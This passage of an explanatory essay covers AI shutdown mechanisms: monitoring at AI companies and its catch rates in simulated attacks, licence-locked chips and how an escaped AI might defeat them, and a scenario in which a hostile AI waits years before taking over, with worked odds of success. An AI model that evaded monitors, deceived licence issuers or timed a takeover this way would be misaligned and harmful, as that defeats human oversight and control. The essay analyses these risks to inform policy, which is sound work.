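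Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes several other designs. At OpenAI, an AI monitor alerts staff to dangerous behaviour, and they must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. A Salesforce product blocks the passwords and permissions that an agent needs for its work. Both depend on someone noticing the problem. Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, running each one ten times. The monitoring caught eight of the 40 attacks in every run and never caught half of them.

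In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed AI chips that would run only with a valid licence. This could stop copies that nobody had found. If licences lasted a week, a copy on stolen chips would stop within a week unless it could renew their licences. The AI might steal the key used to issue licences, or deceive whoever issued them. Countries with access to advanced chips would also have to agree to require the licence check, and millions of chips already in use don't have it. Their owners will replace most of them within several years, so the proposal would be much more useful against an AI that escaped in 2035 than against one that escaped in 2027.

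### An AI that waits

Bostrom would reply to most of this that a capable AI would not reveal itself while people could still switch it off. Yampolskiy develops this idea in *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking*, arguing that an AI that doesn't age could spend decades making itself useful in power grids, finance, healthcare and government. By the time it acted openly, people would depend on it too much to resist.

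Waiting carries risks for the AI as well, because developers replace their models often and might retrain it, catch it, or build a rival that overtakes it. Suppose an AI has a 1% chance of taking over if it tries today and a 90% chance if it can wait ten years. If it has a 20% chance each year of losing its opportunity, the opportunity has about an 11% chance of lasting ten years. Waiting then gives the AI a 9.7% chance of success, which is still much better than 1%. If the yearly risk is 50%, waiting gives it less than a 0.1% chance, and it would do better to try at once.

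Being replaced often could push a hostile AI to act while people could still stop it, unless it expected its successors to share its goals.

In one respect, Yampolskiy's scenario is harder to dismiss than a sudden takeover, because the AI wouldn't have to hide millions of chips. Companies would buy the chips, pay for the electricity and employ the technicians because they wanted the AI's work. Everyone would know where the data centres were, but would have less and less reason to turn them off.

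A simple calculation shows how this changes the decision. Suppose a shutdown costs $C$ and works with probability $s$, and that a hostile AI would otherwise cause a loss of $L$. Shutting it down is worth the cost if people think the chance that it is hostile is greater than

$$p^* = \frac{C}{sL}$$

With $L$ set at 1,000 units of harm, three stages might look like this:

| Stage | Cost of a shutdown | Chance that it works | How sure people need to be that the AI is hostile |
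|---|---|---|---|
| Few people depend on the AI | 1 | 90% | 0.1% |
| Hospitals, banks and power companies depend on it | 50 | 50% | 10% |
| It also runs its own repairs and much of the defence against it | 100 | 10% | 100% |

In the last row, a shutdown isn't worthwhile even if people are certain that the AI is hostile. The figures are invented, and a government that counted human extinction as a far greater loss would act on much weaker evidence.

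People can lower $C$ by practising without the AI, and raise $s$ by keeping repairs and power supplies in human hands. Both measures cost money every year, and the longer the AI behaves well, the harder it will be to persuade anyone to keep paying.
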